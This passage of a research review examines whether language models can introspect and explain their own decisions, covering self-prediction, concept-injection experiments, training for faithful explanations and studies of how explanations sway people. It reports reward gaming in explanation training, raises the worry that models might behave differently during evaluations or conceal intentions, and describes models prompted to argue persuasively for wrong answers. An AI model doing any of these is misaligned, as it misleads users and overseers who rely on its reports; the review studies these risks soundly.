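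| Target model | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

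Before the training, models did about as well as always giving the most common answer to each type of question would. The experiment therefore gives little support to what an LLM without this training says about itself.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts, but the fine-tuning included no questions about its new behaviour. On new prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4 per cent of the time and the old one 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old answers.

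Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might first arrive at "Fuji" internally and then answer "u". This would fit the models' failure to predict, among other things, the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't easily simulate a whole story while producing one word. Explaining a loan decision may also be too hard to do this way, because the model would have to simulate its answers to several altered files and compare them.

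In an online discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a sceptic offered a simpler interpretation, that the models may have learned to treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?" Another participant replied that if different models would give different answers, a model that is consistently right about its own answers must be introspecting, at least minimally.

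They may both be right. A model that just works out its answer and reports the third letter has an advantage over outsiders, who would arrive at different answers, so it has privileged access. But it doesn't have to monitor its internal states, any more than a person asked for the second digit of 9 × 4 does.

### Comparisons with near-identical models

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. They therefore included pairs of nearly identical models, such as two copies of one design trained from different random starting points.

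They tested 21 open models, none with special training in self-prediction, on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, where only one is grammatical. A model's actual preference is the difference in the log probabilities it assigns to the two sentences:

actual preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers measured each model's stated preferences by asking it which sentence was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable. They then calculated how strongly those stated preferences correlated with the model's own actual preferences and with those of every other model.

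Both measures usually favoured the grammatical sentence, but they often disagreed on individual pairs. The more similar two models were, the better one's statements fitted the other's probabilities. A model's statements fitted its own probabilities no better than this similarity effect predicted. A second task, about which word should come next, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

This doesn't contradict the results for models trained to predict themselves, but a near-copy of Llama might have predicted Llama as well as Llama did, and those experiments didn't test that. The experiment with Claude's answers comes closest to testing it, since the old and new versions of GPT-4o were very similar, but nobody trained the old version to predict the new one. In practice, this may not matter much to a lender, because outsiders rarely have a near-copy of a commercial LLM.

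### Swapping explanations

Mayne and colleagues looked for privileged access in ordinary explanations, as part of their 2026 simulatability study. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The observers came from other families too. The following table shows the normalized gain (the share of the possible improvement in the observers' predictions):

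| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every family, and it remained when the outside models were stronger. But it was small, as explanations from other families gave 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. The advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points is also measured in normalized gain, not accuracy. Observers were right about 72 per cent of the time without an explanation, so it amounts to roughly one extra correct prediction in every 80 to 200.

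Hidden reasoning may account for part of the advantage. Four of the five families write private reasoning before they answer, and a model can draw on this text when it explains itself, while an outside model never sees it. This part of the advantage comes from having extra text to read, so the developer could remove it by showing the outside model the same text. Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning, had the smallest advantage. If self-knowledge accounted for 1.7 points in every family, reasoning could explain another 0.6 to 2.6 points in the other four.

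Gemma's 1.7 points need another explanation. Mayne and colleagues attribute them to introspection, but similarity between models could also be responsible. A model's general beliefs about heart disease, for example, influence both its predictions and what it writes about them, and a closely related model might share those beliefs. The main comparison excluded models from the same family, so it can't rule out similarity.

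The outside models also hadn't studied the target's other decisions. Each one explained its own answer to the question, which happened to match the target's. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's inputs and outputs, but this goes beyond what they tested. A lender could show an outside model hundreds of earlier decisions, or fit a regression to them, as Freedman and Toni did.

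### A stricter definition of introspection

How much of this counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), by Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which an LLM introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps cause the description. The paper's example is an LLM that wrote a sentence and then correctly inferred its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each piece of text is chosen.

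Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition of introspection is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he then reports a fever, his report is accurate and the fever helped to cause it, but he has only read a thermometer. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

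They tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models wrote factual, neutral or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second test, a model judged its own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence, and none did better than chance.

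The result shows that a plausible self-report can come entirely from a model reading its own output. It is weaker evidence about internal states, because temperature isn't really an internal state. The program that picks the text applies the temperature setting after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the network could only have inferred it from the text.

Taken literally, the stricter definition would also exclude self-prediction. Anyone who can run GPT-4o can give it the unfinished sentence and read off the second letter with near-perfect reliability, which takes no more effort than asking what it would write. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder and colleagues' experiments as evidence of privileged self-access. Their definition suits cases where an outsider would have to investigate the network extensively to learn what the model can easily report.

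### Injected thoughts

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised an experiment on a state of this kind. The researcher first records an LLM's activations on text about a concept, such as bread, and on neutral text. The difference between them is a vector v that represents the concept. While the model answers a question, a program adds this vector to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

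where α sets the strength. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may be injecting a "thought" into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Nothing in the prompt reveals the answer, so a model that is consistently right must be responding to its internal state. Lindsey found that some Claude models detected injections part of the time, with few false alarms.

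Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models:

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

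These rates leave out incoherent responses, which strong injections often produce. With so few control trials, the true rate of false alarms could be several per cent.

The models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify it. Their wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant things unrelated to the injected concept. Even when a model named the concept correctly, it may not have recognized it, because an injected vector pushes a model to talk about its concept in any conversation. Qwen3 named the concept much less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the answer began.

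Injection also made the models more likely to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, Qwen3 agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so Lederman and Mahowald still think that part of the effect is real. At many other layers, however, the models were as likely to report an injection in a different model as in themselves.

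This is good evidence that a model has privileged access to one fact, that something unusual is happening inside its network, but it gives little reason to trust the model's explanations of its decisions, where the content matters most. A lender, for example, needs to know that debt caused a refusal, and a vague signal with a guess attached wouldn't help.

### Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's two conditions

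In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that a model's report about itself depends on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of those states. An LLM that labels a review "positive" uses its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself.

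They first examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations on short descriptions of actions and used them to sort the descriptions into two groups. After seeing some labelled examples, the model labelled new ones with accuracy well above chance, apparently by consulting its own activations.

Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the same number of examples, using only the word representations that enter the network. The classifiers did at least as well as the model. In a version where the groups were based on whether an action was unethical, the researchers shuffled the ethical labels before deriving the groups, so the groups no longer matched the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group.

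An experiment on conflicting information, such as a prompt stating that the capital of France is Rome, gave the same result. The model had to predict, using three categories, how strongly its internal states favoured the answer it had learned in training. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 per cent. Classifiers given only two words from the prompt, here "France" and "Rome", scored 50 and 57 per cent.

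These results show that the original experiments don't establish privileged access, but they don't show that the models lack it. A model could use its internal states and still do no better than a classifier that relies on the words. The shuffled groups are also a very hard test, because they correspond to an arbitrary pattern of activations. Similarly, a person can report being hungry but couldn't report an arbitrary pattern of activity among brain cells.

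The second experiment they criticized was Lindsey's. They accepted that it meets the condition of privileged access. But every trial was either normal or involved an injection, so a model could succeed just by noticing that something was unusual. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its activations directly.

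Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only choices were an injection or nothing. They also often reported an injection in the gaslight condition. When Singh and colleagues added prompt manipulation as a third choice, Llama performed close to chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't test the Claude model from the original experiment because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

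This is a convincing objection to the claim that models can tell when their activations have been interfered with, but a weaker objection to the broader claim that they monitor their own states. A prompt about an obsession also changes the activations, so a model that reports an intrusive thought in the gaslight condition may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model that really does monitor its states could make this mistake.

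Two other papers take a more favourable view of the injection experiments. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a real signal followed by an invented account fits an influential theory of human introspection proposed by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published six months after the critique, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still treat the experiments as the most direct evidence of privileged access. They also cite trained explainers, which usually work best on the model they were copied from. They conclude that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

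Neither paper settles whether LLMs monitor themselves, because a monitor and a simple alarm could give identical answers. Singh and colleagues want researchers to look inside the network for a separate process that represents the model's own states. They think this is realistic because, unlike psychologists, researchers can observe every step of an LLM's computation.

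## Training models to explain themselves accurately

Developers can try to make self-explanations more accurate without first settling whether LLMs monitor themselves. Pres and colleagues point out that standard training scores each output separately. A model can therefore learn to give a plausible account of itself without learning to make that account match what it does elsewhere. Several research groups have tried to fix this with much the same recipe:

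1. Change something in an input, run the model again and record whether and how its output changes.
2. Turn the result into a correct statement, such as "Without the debts, the answer would change to 'approved'", or into a rule for scoring statements that the model writes itself.
3. Train the model to write the correct statement, or statements that score highly.
4. Test the model on new inputs, and preferably on new kinds of change.

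Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on correct statements. Plunkett and colleagues used it to train models to state the weights behind their choices. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several explanations, each gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Supervised training requires correct explanations, which are hard to obtain. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs explanations by finding a word that influenced each classification and writing an explanation based on it. It calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because they are more likely than the model's own to pass a test of faithfulness, but not certain to.

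### Predicting the effect of removing a hint

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoided this problem by asking for a statement that an experiment can fully settle. They call the model being explained the target, and the model that learns to describe it the explainer:

1. Take a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and add a hint that names one of the four answers at random, such as "The answer is B".
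2. Run the target with and without the hint.
3. Write down the result, which is either that the answer would stay the same without the hint or that it would change to a particular letter.
4. Show the explainer the question and the hint, ask how the answer would change without the hint, and fine-tune it to give the correct statement.

They worded the hints so that the target's answer changed in roughly half of the cases. The explainer didn't see the target's answers, so it had to work those out too. The results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, were:

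| Explainer | Whole statement right | Answer without the hint right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 35.3% |

The untrained model predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, so it greatly underestimated the influence of hints.

The trained Qwen model led Llama by 25 points when Qwen was the target. When Llama was the target, Llama led by only 7 points, getting 64 per cent of the statements right to Qwen's 57 per cent. A copy of the target can answer the question itself while ignoring the hint, whereas another model would often choose a different answer. This probably explains both leads, although Qwen's looks like privileged access, and it may also explain Binder and colleagues' results.

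Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe what a model's internal features respond to, and to predict what happens when a program replaces some of its activations. A copy of the target again did better than an unrelated model. But a closely similar model was enough for describing features, since Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B, described the newer model's features as well as the newer model did.

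### Which model the explanation describes

In these experiments, the target is a frozen copy, so training changes only the explainer. This training may also change how the explainer itself would answer the test. Li and colleagues accept that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they consider it more useful to explain the existing model. A lender could do the same, with the original LLM making the decisions and the trained copy explaining them.

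If the same LLM makes decisions and explains them, training it to explain could also change its decisions, leaving its explanations out of date. Suppose that before training, the LLM refuses a loan applicant but would approve her if she had no debts. After training, it would refuse her even without the debts. If it then writes "I would have approved the loan without the debts", that explanation is correct only for the original model.

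*Introspective Coupling* (2026) examines this problem by comparing a trained model's explanations with its own behaviour and with that of the original model. The title refers to cases where the explanations match the trained model's behaviour better than the original's. The paper reports that explanations track the change in behaviour, even though all the training examples describe the original. If this holds widely, developers won't have to repeat all the measurements each time a model changes slightly.

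### Rewarding the mention of influential factors

People can only ask about a hint if they know it is there. A loan applicant who reads a refusal letter, for example, usually doesn't know which parts of the file to ask about. Cheah and colleagues therefore trained models to mention influential factors in their ordinary explanations, without being asked about any particular factor.

They inserted either a random word into a question or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If it answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when Jordan "secretly" stays late, its explanation should mention "secretly". The reward for each explanation was:

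| | Mentions the insertion | Doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the decision | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion didn't change the decision | 0 | 1 |

The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the decision, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only 0.5 on average. For each question the model wrote 16 explanations, and training favoured those with above-average rewards.

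The following table shows the effect on Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. The familiar tasks are new questions from the two datasets used in training, and the unseen tasks come from two other datasets:

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks: before | Familiar tasks: after | Unseen tasks: before | Unseen tasks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
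| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

Training worked well on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the score of 0.69 is impressive, but the other three were 0.25 or lower. Opinions may carry over to new tasks more easily because they always come from the same short list of phrases, while the random words vary.

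Learning to report one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. Llama's score on random words rose from 0.05 to 0.18 after training on opinions, but its score on opinions rose only from 0.04 to 0.06 after training on random words. For the 0.18 result, the paper's discussion swaps the training and test insertions shown in its table. Qwen gained almost nothing in either direction on familiar tasks.

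Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. On familiar tasks, the correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose to 0.55 for random words and 0.59 for opinions. But the models' ordinary explanations still omitted these influences, and often included generic statements, such as that the word had not affected the decision. An LLM trained this way might correctly answer yes when an auditor asks whether employment status changed a decision, yet omit it from the letter explaining the decision to the applicant.

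### Looking for signs of gaming

Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to earn the reward in ways its designers didn't intend. Cheah and colleagues looked for two such shortcuts. The first was to copy large parts of the question into the explanation, so that the inserted word was bound to appear. They found no significant increase in the overlap between questions and explanations where the model had correctly mentioned an influential insertion. The second was to write very little, which reduces mentions of words that didn't matter but also gives the reader less context. Explanations did become shorter, especially when they left out the insertion.

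These checks don't show whether the explanation makes sense. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the question is what Remy will want to do next. Llama originally chose "give directions in an organized fashion". When the researchers inserted "tutorially" before "organized", it switched to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, it explained that Remy would be brief, "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts the model's answer and doesn't identify the odd word as the reason for it. The explanation still earned the full reward because it included the word "tutorially".

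Another weakness is that the researchers checked only once, before training, which insertions mattered. They didn't measure how much the models' decisions changed afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from decisions shifting towards the old labels rather than from better explanations.

### Rewarding explanations that help an observer predict

A reward can avoid word-matching by depending on whether someone who reads the explanation can predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this idea to the reasoning that models write before they answer:

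1. Run the model on a question with a hint, and again without it.
2. Show another LLM, the observer, the first question with the model's reasoning and answer, and have it predict the answer without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer gets it right.
4. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

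The model may keep following hints as long as its reasoning reveals that it does. In one test, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last doughnut, and added that the answer was probably no. Before training, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered "no" on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, it again answered "no", but it reasoned that most people would say yes and that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective.

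To score the observer, Hase and Potts used the geometric mean of two rates:

√(share of influential hints detected × share of other hints correctly dismissed)

Training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, the observer detected 87 per cent of influential hints, up from 12 per cent, with less than 3 per cent false alarms. Describing the test to a model in the prompt also helped, but much less.

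The improvement didn't extend far beyond hints of this kind. Training a different model, Qwen3-235B, on hints against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, raised its score only from 53 to 57, while training on hints in favour of an answer raised it from 34 to 72. Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes, in which an LLM wrote a related question, but this raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning. Training on hints didn't help with the related questions, nor did training on related questions help with hints. A model that had learned a general habit of reporting its influences should have done better on all of these.

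A similar reward can work for global self-explanations. In Pres and colleagues' experiment with imaginary coins, the model writes a sequence of n flips with h heads and separately states the coin's probability of heads, p. The reward is the log probability of the sequence if the statement is true:

h log p + (n − h) log(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals h/n, so the model scores highest by describing its own behaviour correctly, and nobody has to supply the right answer. For ten coins not used in this training, the fit between stated and actual probabilities (R²) rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained directly on the other coins' true probabilities did no better, at 0.62.

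Rules in ordinary language are harder to score, because a vague rule is consistent with almost anything. Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up giving "be safe" as their rule in every situation. To prevent this, they asked for rules that specify what the model will and won't write, and had several LLM jurors with different ethical outlooks judge whether each response obeyed the rule. Jurors should disagree more about a vague rule than a precise one. The training data also needs both requests that the model answers and requests that it refuses. Qwen3-8B refused so few requests that the training had almost no refusals to test its rules against.

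### Training on ordinary conversations

Karvonen and colleagues tried to get wider coverage by training a model on the experiments that their CHIVE system had run on real conversations. They showed the model one of its own responses and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change a particular behaviour, as renaming the parameters did in the randomNum example.

This training improved the models' predictions about new conversations, including some from a different source, and about planted hints, which the training had never covered. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the trained models scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8 at predicting the effects of edits to new conversations. But Opus had not been trained on these models and had only read the same conversations.

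The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's data and found no sign of privileged access, because each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues may have found a different result because their explainer had to work out what the target would have said, while here the explainer could read the target's response.

Training on complete explanations was less successful. The larger of the two models, with 397 billion parameters, improved from 59 to 68 per cent accuracy at recognising when a hint had caused its answer. The 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. When explaining new conversations, the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which is why their explanations misled strong observers. Learning to judge a proposed cause evidently doesn't teach a model to find the right one.

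### Changing the behaviour to fit the explanation

When an explanation and a model's behaviour disagree, developers can change either. *Position* presents both options as cases of self-consistency, and proposes that developers train for it directly. In one version, training maximises

L + λ E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

where L measures success at the ordinary training task, φ scores how well a set of outputs y fit together given their inputs x, and λ sets how much this counts. One of the outputs can be the model's description of itself. The same formula also covers other kinds of consistency, such as giving the same answer whatever the user believes.

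Suppose the lender's LLM states that employment status doesn't affect its decisions, but it does. Training could correct the mismatch by changing the explanation, so that the LLM reports the influence, or by changing the behaviour, so that its original statement becomes true. Changing the behaviour is better if the lender thinks employment status shouldn't count. But if the LLM had stated a bad policy, training its behaviour to match would make it follow that policy more strictly.

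Pres and colleagues tried both options on the rules Llama-3.1-8B gives for which requests it refuses. They measured how much the rules helped an observer predict the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, expressed as a normalized gain. Training the explanations raised the gain from −9 to 81 per cent. Training the behaviour reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but the gain fell to −29 per cent and refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. An equal mixture of the two achieved a gain of 66 per cent, with 3.5 per cent of harmful requests succeeding.

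The stated rules may not have been essential to the safer behaviour. The researchers also tested whether the model refused and complied in the cases its rules specified. A comparison model, trained on an LLM's judgments of its responses without reference to any stated rule, did slightly better than the model trained to follow its rules.

*Position* acknowledges that demanding consistency could make models too rigid for tasks that need flexibility. It also considers the objection that its proposal only moves the difficulty to choosing φ, and replies that recognising whether two responses agree is easier than writing responses that do. This reply is convincing for coins, where agreement can be calculated, but less so for rules such as "be safe".

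### Risks of training explanations

Li and colleagues warn that more accurate self-explanations could lead people to rely on them too much. Their best model still got about one in six statements wrong on a narrow task with a fixed format, and a reader can't tell which ones are wrong. In high-stakes cases, they recommend checking self-explanations with experiments or by examining the model's internals. People may be less inclined to check if errors become rarer.

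A model may also learn to pass the test instead of learning to explain itself, as the "tutorially" example suggests. People can't easily prevent this by judging the explanations. *Position* notes that people are particularly susceptible to persuasive rationales, and recommends using human feedback sparingly.

The hardest problem is that all these rewards depend on an experiment that reveals the right answer. Pres and colleagues expect their method to miss rare behaviours, because training can only reward explanations of behaviour that occurs during it. Developers can estimate how far accuracy extends by leaving whole kinds of influence out of training and then testing the model on them. So far, such tests have mostly given weak results, with Karvonen and colleagues' yes-or-no predictions the main exception.

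Even this isn't possible for questions that no clean experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues argue that results on checkable questions are still informative, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder ones. Success on checkable questions is weaker evidence about how a method will do on the harder ones.

Training could even make concealment easier. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that understands itself better might learn to behave differently during evaluations. *Position* raises a similar concern, but replies that a model trained to describe its behaviour faithfully might report that it intends to deceive. That reply depends on honesty about hints and coins carrying over to cases where honesty would disadvantage the model, which none of these experiments tested.

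## What users and the law need from each kind of explanation

A refused loan applicant usually wants that one decision explained, so they can correct a mistake, contest the refusal or improve their chances next time. An auditor wants to know whether the lender treats some groups worse than others, and a developer wants to know where the model goes wrong. Even a true explanation can mislead any of them if it is the wrong kind.

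Suppose the lender's formula makes the decisions, and the lender tells each refused applicant what would have led to an approval. High earners in debt who aren't self-employed learn that they needed to clear their debts. Low earners learn that they needed a high income and, if they are in debt and not self-employed, that they also needed to clear their debts. These statements are all true and cover every kind of applicant the lender refuses, but none of them mentions employment status. An auditor could read every letter without discovering that a high earner in debt gets the loan if self-employed and is refused otherwise.

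A true global explanation can mislead an applicant in a similar way. The lender could say that self-employment makes no difference to the average score. A high earner in debt might then decide against becoming self-employed, although it would raise their score from 50 to 70.

People may also read more into an explanation than it contains. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites evidence that users draw conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single decisions, and an argument that simplified local explanations can make people overestimate how well they understand a model.

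### Experiments with local and global explanations

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether the kind of explanation affects people's ability to notice unfairness. They trained a simple model on American criminal records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with race as one of the features. Half of the 160 participants saw predictions from a second version, trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

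- **Feature weights (global):** how strongly each feature counts for or against a defendant.
- **Group statistics (global):** the share of past defendants in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome.
- **Counterfactuals (local):** the changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction.
- **Similar cases (local):** the outcomes of past defendants with the same or similar records.

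Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. For two of them, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the original model's prediction. Participants rated these two less fair than the others, and the gap was larger with local explanations. The overall effect of explanation type on this gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but the gap was significantly larger with counterfactuals than with feature weights.

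The counterfactuals stated that the prediction would have been different for a defendant of another race. This lowered the ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. A third of the participants thought it was fair or had no firm view. Global explanations made people who already trusted machine learning more confident that the predictions were fair.

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners whether a network would label each of 40 images "zebra". The explanations showed how much concepts such as stripes contributed, either in general or for the image in question:

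| Explanations shown | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% |
| Global | 28 | 65% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% |

Schrouff and colleagues caution that the task favoured local explanations, because each question was about a single image and many of the images were unusual, such as one of a cross between a zebra and a donkey. No group saw only local explanations, so the study can't show whether the global ones added anything, although some participants reported using both. The benefit was much smaller on images that the network got wrong, where accuracy was 74 per cent with both kinds of explanation and 68 per cent with neither, a difference that could be due to chance.

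People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations they understand. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) found that participants understood global explanations less well than local ones, yet many preferred the global ones, which were longer. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) offered participants both kinds, and about as many based their trust on global explanations as on local ones.

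People who notice that a model is unfair don't necessarily correct for it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations helped people recognise direct bias, where a model uses a protected feature such as gender, but not indirect bias, where another feature acts as a proxy for it. Explanations also led people to accept the model's biases, so they treated men and women less fairly in their own decisions, even when they had recognised that the model was unfair.

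### Persuasive explanations of wrong answers

LLMs can write fluent explanations for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told LLMs to convince readers of wrong answers to 500 common-sense questions. Each wrong answer was only slightly worse than the right one. Online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after they read the explanation.

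GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating by 0.57, from 2.96 to 3.53, while Claude's raised it by 0.06 and GPT-3.5's by 0.10. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 was the most persuasive, because the workers probably used the scale differently. Their average ratings before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three models, although the questions were the same.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found right and wrong answers, also on a five-point scale. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by 0.47 points on questions about social situations and 0.45 on general common-sense questions, but arguments for right answers lowered their ratings by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that when an LLM argues that an obvious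 answer is "plausible", readers may infer that it is only plausible.

As a result, readers became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the social questions, right answers scored about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones when there was no argument, but only 1.0 higher with an argument in favour. The gap was also 1.0 when readers saw arguments on both sides.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers on a seven-point scale. Each answer came with an explanation written by an LLM, and 30 of the 40 answers were wrong. In about 65 per cent of cases, participants based their rating mainly on the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling them apart, with average trust of 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for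 right ones. The most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics.

In all three studies, the researchers chose the answers and asked an LLM to argue for or against them. The results show that fluent explanations can mislead people, but not how often a model's explanations of its own answers do so. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to ordinary use by testing answers that DeepSeek-R1 had actually given to difficult science and mathematics problems. They chose problems so that half of the answers were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school but generally couldn't solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each group:

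| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their results for full reasoning don't fit this conclusion well. With full reasoning, people accepted right answers more often by 15 percentage points and wrong answers by only 2, and they made as many correct judgments as people who saw the two-sided arguments. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to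 chance.

Arguments on both sides may be more useful when people can't judge an answer themselves. Palta and colleagues' participants could already recognise most of the right answers, and the arguments gave them reasons to doubt their own judgment. Palod and colleagues' participants did little better than guessing without help, so there were fewer right answers that the arguments could make them doubt.

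### The case for actionable explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues see this persuasiveness as a danger. They doubt that the usual tests of faithfulness suit LLMs, and they propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take effective action.

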